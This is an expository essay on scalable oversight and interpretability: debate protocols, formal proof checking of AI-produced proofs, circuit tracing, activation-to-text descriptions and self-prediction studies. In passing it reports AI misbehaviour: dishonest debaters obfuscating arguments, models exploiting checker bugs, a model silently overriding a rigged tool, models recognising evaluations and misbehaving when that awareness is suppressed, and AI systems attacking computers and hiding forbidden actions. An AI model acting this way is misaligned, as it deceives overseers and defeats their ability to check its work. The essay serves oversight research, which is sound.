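If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing time can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover will be wrong half the time on average. A prover that is guessing has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. The verifier doesn't learn how the prover tells the graphs apart.

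IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can reliably tell true claims from false ones by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Around 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to prove that the two classes are the same, a result written IP = PSPACE.

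Their method can be illustrated with a logic puzzle of 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, like the ones that theorists encode in networks to prove that verification is NP-hard. Suppose a prover claims that the puzzle has exactly *K* solutions. The verifier could never try all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, but can do this instead:

1. Turn the puzzle into a formula that equals 1 for a solution and 0 for any other combination. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *c*), and the full formula multiplies all 1,200 clauses together. The prover's claim is now that the formula's values over all the combinations add up to *K*.
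2. Ask the prover for the same total with the first variable left open, which is a polynomial *p*(*x*) in one variable. Check that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = *K*.
3. Choose a random number *s*, set the first variable to *s*, and ask the prover to justify the total *p*(*s*) in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After 300 rounds, every variable has a number. Put the numbers into the formula and check the last total directly.

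If *K* is wrong, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places, so at a random *s* the false one almost certainly gives a false total, and the prover must defend another false claim. The verifier keeps the numbers manageable by using only their remainders after division by a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰. The chance that the verifier accepts a wrong count after all 300 rounds is then less than 3,600 in 2³⁰⁰.

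If *K* is zero, the claim is that no solution exists, and such claims usually have no short written proof. "No permitted input makes this network produce a forbidden output" is a claim of the same kind. If the network's input length is limited, the claim falls within PSPACE, so a fast verifier could check it by questioning a strong enough prover, even if the network were far more capable than the verifier. But the only general way for the prover to compute its polynomials is to add up something like 2³⁰⁰ terms, which no machine can do. The theorem leaves open whether a suitable prover could exist.

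### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a method of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person who couldn't have answered it alone decides which one won. Suppose the first system claims that a trillion-step calculation ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory held halfway through. The second system picks the half it thinks contains a mistake, and they repeat the process with that half. After 40 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand.

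Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that this result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that power, a dishonest debater can exploit what the paper calls the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

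Their example uses a number *x* that is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of *x*. Her opponent can run a quick test showing that *x* is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method could find them in a reasonable time, so he can't tell which range to attack. If he picks the wrong one, she wins. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also emerged without prompting in experiments Barnes described in 2020.

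An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proved that the honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more, and that the judge has to examine only a few steps. The dishonest debater can no longer rely on ten vague claims, because the full list of divisions would be far too long to write. But honest debaters have to write everything out too, which for a large piece of software would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism beforehand.

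*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the short arguments and changes the second debater's job. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the matter into *q* subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
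4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they return to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. At the bottom level, a person judges the small claim that remains.

At each level, Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error if his estimates are inconsistent with the one he gave a level earlier and she correctly identified the direction of the error. At the bottom level, the person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

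In the example with the secret primes, Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. These estimates imply that *x* is not prime, as he knows, and give each of Alice's subclaims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case he is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she divides that range into ten again, his error falls to about one point.

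The main theorem uses a number ρ that measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε.

- If an honest Alice can answer every question that comes up, and her arguments are stable with the given ρ, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the depth of the debate.
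- For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob limits her average reward to her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small margin η. He needs a circuit whose size is proportional to *q*2³*q*·*nd*²/η² at most, where *n* is the length of the question and the exponent of 2 is 3*q*, and the circuit can use Alice's own strategy as a component.

A second theorem describes a training process in which Alice settles on the strategy that does best against Bob's best response. If her arguments almost always meet the conditions, her accuracy exceeds 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a target the overseers choose. If they set ε at 0.1 per cent, she answers more than 99.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

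Equal capacity helps the overseers here because they could build Bob from a copy of Alice and give him more computing time. The extra time might be enormous, though. With two subclaims at each level, the factor *q*2^(3*q*) is 128, and with ten it is almost 11 billion. The second theorem also requires η to be as small as ε/ρ^(*d*+1). For ρ = 4 and a depth of ten, this multiplies the bound on Bob's size by 4²², or about 18 trillion. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only in the loose sense common in complexity theory.

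The stability condition suits some subjects better than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If each of those studies has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the majority changes with a probability of at most 20 per cent, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But in a mathematical proof every step must hold, so a proof with *q* subclaims has ρ = *q*. The protocol improves on a fully written argument only when ρ is much smaller than *q*, so proofs gain little from it.

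An unstable argument makes Alice lose even when she is right, but rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one. A more serious problem for oversight is that the guarantee against dishonesty is an average over questions. If Alice is wrong about one question in 200, it might be the most important one.

### Results that people accepted before they understood them

An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because it used a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's six authors later found and corrected the error. Mathematicians increasingly guard against such errors by having a computer check each step of a proof. In 2026, these checks let them accept results from AI systems before anyone understood why the results were true.

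Some results are so easy to check that they hardly need a formal proof. The *Jacobian conjecture*, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn *n* numbers into *n* others using polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture was that another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points could ever land in the same place. With the AI model Fable, people found a counterexample in three dimensions, which Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives in full. With *w* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

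(*w*³*z* + *y*²*w*(1 + 3*w*), *y* + 3*xw*²*z* + 3*xy*²(1 + 3*w*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A schoolchild could check the three points with arithmetic, and algebra software can confirm the determinant almost instantly.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao counts 1,329 coefficients in the determinant that must all vanish, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Checking the map doesn't reveal why the coefficients vanish. Nobody still doubted the result when Tao wrote his article, which he did partly to work out an explanation with fewer apparent miracles.

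A counterexample can't prove that something doesn't exist. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the *permanent* of a matrix. For a matrix with the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Efficient methods exist for computing large determinants using only addition and multiplication, but the proofs show that no such method exists for large permanents, because the number of operations must grow faster than any power of *n*, the number of rows.

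Both proofs come with files for Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step, and MIT lecture notes describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote a day later that he understood only a little of how the proofs work, but considered them certified well beyond the usual standard for a mathematics journal paper. His confidence depended on the kernel and the statement of the theorem, so he didn't need to know anything about the models.

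The checker still needs a computer that can handle the proof, and the capacity required depends on the proof's length, however capable the system that found it. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

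### What can go wrong with a formal check

The kernel could have a bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture that two separate Lean checkers accepted. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) said he had not seen any system do this without being asked, but he thought the checkers themselves needed to be proved correct.

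Anthropic's Claude wrote such a checker, called con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. Mathematicians then used con-leche to check the Riemann proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the older kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A bug could also remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. The two versions are very unlikely to have the same bug.

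A wrong statement is harder to guard against. The post on Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this in two lines of code. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. According to Maier, the Lean version of the 9/4 theorem establishes the exponent but not the exact minimum for each size, so the threshold of 1,296 rows relies on the paper alone.

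*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. One example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a single method that works for every text, but mathematicians can still settle what a particular sentence means. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the written argument is faulty. But people who want to understand the result will read the written argument, which the kernel has not checked.

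### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, bases much of his hope for scalable oversight on the principle that evaluating work is easier than generating it. His *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a large program written by a language model. People would miss many of its subtle bugs, but they could much more easily judge whether a possible bug pointed out by a second model was real. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples such as sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and hardly any time to check.

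John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that the principle does not always hold. People often cite NP to support it, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. It can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a clearer one. This is a good answer as long as the system can supply one. If someone multiplies two secret primes, nobody else can easily tell that the result is the product of exactly two primes, but anyone can check this if given the primes. An overseer could refuse all answers that come without such evidence, but whoever produced the answer may not have any. For example, training a capable network doesn't give its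 developers a proof of how it will behave.

Wentworth's more serious objection is that a reviewer checking that software is secure has to rule out every attack, while an adversary needs only one good place to hide a flaw. He thinks reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching errors is enough to make delegation useful. He had also looked at entries from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone pointed it out.

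That supports Leike's hope that AI critics can help people find flaws. But software may still be insecure when the critics find nothing, because they may have missed a flaw or chosen not to report it. In the secret primes example, even an honest critic who knows that the argument has a flaw can't find it. Wentworth is therefore right that people can't count on checking being easier, but they can often arrange their work so that it is, as Christiano says. Experiments are needed to find out how much useful work could still be done under such an arrangement.

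### Claims that nobody can yet state exactly

Freivalds' check needs the three matrices, and Lean needs a formal statement. The claim "this system is safe" is not yet precise enough for either kind of method. To make it precise, someone would have to define which events count as harm, which inputs and environments the claim covers, and how long it has to hold.

Debate needs less precision because people can judge the smallest claims without a formal definition. However, its theorems treat those judgements as correct by definition. If people can't tell whether a step in a plan is harmful by looking at it in isolation, they may reward the wrong debater even when the protocol works well.

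Checking a system's answers also doesn't establish what the system will do next, any more than a finite set of tests does. Even a file that contains a correct proof can do harm. The post on Xena describes isolating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the computer before compiling it, because the code could in theory have deleted all of the user's files.

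## How far researchers have got in explaining real networks and brains

A proof checker can verify a proof without any explanation of how the system that wrote it works. Interpretability researchers want that explanation, and they have come closest to a full one for networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock.

### Modular addition

In *modular addition*, totals wrap round to zero at a fixed number, as hours do at twelve, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a transformer with a little over 200,000 weights adds this way with 113 in place of 12. They had trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For thousands of training steps it got only those pairs right, then fairly suddenly began to get the others right too.

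The trained network turned out to use trigonometry. To add *a* and *b*, it does roughly the following:

1. It converts each number into a point on a circle by computing cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
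4. It repeats this for several values of *k* and adds up the scores.

The last step matters because one wave hardly separates the candidates. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used five values of *k*, and a wrong answer that scores well on one wave scores badly on another. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except those five waves, the network did slightly better, which is good evidence that they had found the part that computes the answer.

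Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues revised this account by showing that some networks add the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, at a distance |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the centre. If *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, the average falls near the centre and that wave gives little information about the answer. The network's scores therefore depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, unlike those of the original algorithm.

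There was also a gap in the middle. Neurons with ReLU outputs can't multiply, so how do they get from half the angle to the whole one? Chun Hei Yip and colleagues answered this in 2024 for networks of Zhong's kind, using the fact that

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos θ,

where φ runs once round the circle. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. With enough neurons, the rectangles add up to nearly the right total. In 2025, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that Zhong's two algorithms are really one, because the internal representations have the same shape in both kinds of network.

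Able mathematicians needed more than two years to turn a complete description of a tiny network into an explanation of most of its parts, and the researchers still disagree about how many algorithms there are. They had enough capacity but lacked the right way to look at the weights.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

An explanation of a network can fit every experiment researchers try and still be wrong or incomplete. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which the explanation is used to prove how accurate the network is. Running the network on every input would also prove this, without any understanding of how it works, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof.

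They tried this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 networks and compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table gives approximate figures for three of these methods.

| What the proof uses | How many cases it has to cover | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 64⁴, or 16.8 million | 99.9 per cent |
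| The way the network averages over the numbers it reads | In the region of 64³, or 262,000 | 95 per cent |
| The tendency to attend more to larger numbers | In the region of 64², or 4,100 | 80 per cent |

The second proof works because the network's output depends on a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. The worst lists contain at most three different numbers, so the proof doesn't need to check lists with four different ones. The third proof also uses the fact that the network learned to give a number attention based mostly on its size, so one simple rule can replace a big table of attention scores.

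Both results hold for all 16.8 million inputs, but the shorter proofs guarantee less. The simple rule never matches the weights exactly, and the difference looks like random noise. A proof has to assume that this noise always causes the largest possible error. These worst-case errors add up from one part of the network to the next, even though most of the noise cancels out in practice. Gross and colleagues regarded this as the main obstacle to scaling up the method, and a language model has many more parts across which errors can add up. A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy would also be little use against a rare and dangerous behaviour, which could occur entirely within the other 5 per cent of inputs.

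The method has been more useful for catching bad explanations. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn to combine the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues later proposed a different algorithm for the same networks. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to turn each account into a proof, but neither gave a meaningful guarantee. They then found structure that both accounts had missed. Using it, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, in a third of the time that trying every pair would take. Their own explanation could not guarantee that accuracy for the other 55 per cent.

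### Tracing circuits in language models

A single neuron in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated things. One popular remedy is to train a second network, typically a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of *features*. There are millions of features, but only a few are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

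Rewriting a model's activity loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss by putting the rewritten activity back into the model at a single layer. The model then usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was a rough extrapolation, but a useful correction to papers that reported the same losses on a scale where they looked small.

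Anthropic's researchers went further in 2025 by tracing how features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model*, which uses more interpretable components in place of the original model's feedforward layers. For any one prompt, they could then draw an *attribution graph* showing which features activated which others on the way to the output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

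Graphs like this explain only part of what a model does. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for about half of the prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the components left about 22 per cent of the variation in the feedforward layers' outputs unexplained. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to read. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, which is often what one would most like to know.

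Researchers can restore the missing accuracy for a particular prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a *local* replacement model that adds back whatever the new components got wrong, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. The graph shows this correction as a separate error term, but nobody knows what that term means.

Even a replacement that matches every output could give the wrong account of how the original network works. For example, the original might work out an answer in two steps, while the replacement learns to jump from the input to the answer in one. Training encourages this because it rewards explanations that use few features, and skipping the middle step uses fewer.

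### Turning internal activity into text

A newer approach uses a language model to describe the activity in words instead of diagrams. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an *activation*, the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer while processing one token, and writes a few hundred words about it. The second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction.

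This reward doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle have invented a code. To discourage that, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

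These descriptions have mostly been useful for suggesting where to look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English question in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers then searched the training data and found questions that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

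In another test, the researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-finished couplet, turned both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

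The most important use so far may be detecting suspicions that a model doesn't express. In 7 of 16 sets of tests, Claude never wrote that it might be under evaluation, but the descriptions mentioned this in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but the rate rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signs of being tested and fell when they weakened them. It also tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

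The descriptions also contain many false claims. One, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. These findings come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. It is harder to establish whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

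In this rare case, the two systems have equal capacity, at least in memory, because the one that writes the descriptions has the same architecture as the model it describes. But describing an activation takes far more computing time than producing it. The model produces an activation in part of a single pass, while a description takes about 500 tokens, with a pass for each. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce longer ones.

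Even with unlimited time, researchers would get a working explanation of only one moment in a model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method can't currently show which algorithms a model implements or how its representations combine across layers. For a network that does modular addition, the method might show that the network is representing the number 2, but it wouldn't show the cosines the network uses to compute the sum.

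Tools that need less computation give less detail. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation tends to produce later, by averaging how small changes to the activation affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The improved lens still uses one matrix multiplication per layer, so it can run on far more text than a system that writes paragraphs.

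### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like an accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal how an AI model works. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer had full explanation as their main goal.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers removed a component to find out what it did, other components often compensated, which spoiled the experiment. The systems had also become harder to study, because an agent's behaviour now depends on long chains of reasoning and on the tools it uses.

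They also thought that full explanation was often unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of the standard alignment tests Anthropic ran, partly because it could tell they were tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this with very little idea of how the rest of the model worked. Nanda and colleagues now want researchers to prove a method's worth on tasks like this one, and advise trying the simplest tools first.

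This is somewhat more credible because Nanda, whose explanation of modular addition was the field's showpiece, helped write it. But he and his colleagues say they can't rule out that full explanation would work with more time and investment.

Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that overseers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Lindsey reports that tools for turning activity into text already support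 Anthropic's production monitors, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

These are decisions about how to spend researchers' time. A hospital might stop funding a search for the ultimate causes of a disease because it needs treatments this year, but that wouldn't be evidence of whether the causes can be found.

Some researchers have become more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. In 2023 an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activity is counted separately, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He thinks many apparently unrelated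 jobs have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. The estimate also covers only what activates each neuron, which is just part of explaining what billions of weights do together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits every text researchers have examined may not fit others. Still, if Cammarata is even roughly right, some of the earlier pessimism came from poor instruments.

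### A worm, a fly and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have been trying for much longer, and some of the nervous systems they study are far simpler than their own. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's full behaviour from that map.

Part of the reason is that the wiring map leaves out some of the ways neurons affect each other. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from what the wiring predicted. Some neurons with no direct connection influenced each other by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue.

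In some ways, researchers have done better with the fruit fly, whose brain has about 139,000 neurons. After its wiring diagram appeared in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain using very simple model neurons. They predicted which neurons would respond to sugar and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and most of the predictions they tested were right. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system. Wiring data show which cells connect but not how those cells respond, so they estimated the missing values by training the model to detect motion. The trained model's activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies.

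Models like these predict better than they explain. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries suggests that prediction may be enough to repair a brain, and notes that AI research has already taken this approach. Arjun Bharioke, one of twelve neuroscientists interviewed in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), says building a replica wouldn't count as understanding. He wants general rules for guessing what a group of connected neurons will do, and says the field doesn't have them.

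Missing data explains only part of the difficulty in understanding brains. Humphries points out that recording from a large share of the neurons in a human brain might need so much light that it would heat the tissue and change what the neurons do. But in 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a system with no missing data, a 1970s microprocessor called the MOS 6502. They simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong and two other video games.

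In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong, when it was really part of a general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers. Other standard methods also found real patterns that explained little about how the chip works.

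Textbooks already explain this chip well, in terms of registers, an adder and a clock that keeps the parts in step. Jonas and Kording had a complete description of the chip and enough capacity, but the methods still didn't lead them to that explanation. Interpretability researchers have the same advantage with a neural network, but they could make the same mistake, since disabling components is one of their standard methods too.

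Researchers still struggle to explain systems far simpler than themselves, so equal capacity isn't what is holding them up today. The worm has 302 neurons, while a person has about 86 billion, and neuroscientists still can't fully explain it. The modular-addition network and the microprocessor are also far simpler than the people studying them. The obstacle with the worm is partly missing measurements, and with the networks and the chip it is a lack of good concepts and methods. Some of the difficulty may be fundamental, since finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, but that applies to simple subjects as well as to peers.

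None of this rules out a further obstacle that appears only when a mind tries to understand its equal. Researchers haven't yet tested for one, because both the worm they can't explain and the subjects they have explained best are much simpler than a human mind.

To test whether an examiner's capacity limits what it can explain, researchers would need to keep the subject the same and vary the examiner's capacity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closest. They built systems from three Claude models of different capability, but each system describes the model it was built from, so the examiner and the subject change together. The system for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, reconstructed activations less accurately than the others, yet its descriptions scored best on four of five tests of how informative they were. The systems also had different amounts of training, so the comparison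 can't show whether peers become harder to explain as they become more capable.

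## Experiments in which models explain themselves and other models

Researchers can keep the subject fixed and vary the examiner by training several language models to answer the same questions about one of them. A model can also be its own examiner, so that the two have equal capacity. In several experiments, a model answered questions about itself better than a bigger model did, which is the opposite of what the informal argument suggests.

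### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data about that behaviour. In a typical question, the model was given the start of a sentence and had to predict the second character of its own continuation, without first writing out the continuation or any reasoning. In other questions, it had to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would pick the option that made more money.

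Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of each model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, below GPT-4o's 49.4 per cent on itself.

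Because each model did better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it had not simply memorised facts about its old behaviour.

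The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of their reply, the main character of a story they would write, or whether their film review would be favourable. On another task, Llama had to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

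Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then report the second letter, "u". This would explain why it fails on long replies, because a model can't produce a whole story internally before writing its first word. It would also help explain the model's advantage in predicting itself, since the model already contains the machinery that produces the answer, much as an overseer with a copy of a model can predict the original by running the copy. A model could do this without having any explanation of why it continues the sentence as it does. The proofs about self-prediction allow this, since they only rule out a model predicting itself correctly on every question.

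### Explaining a model's internal features

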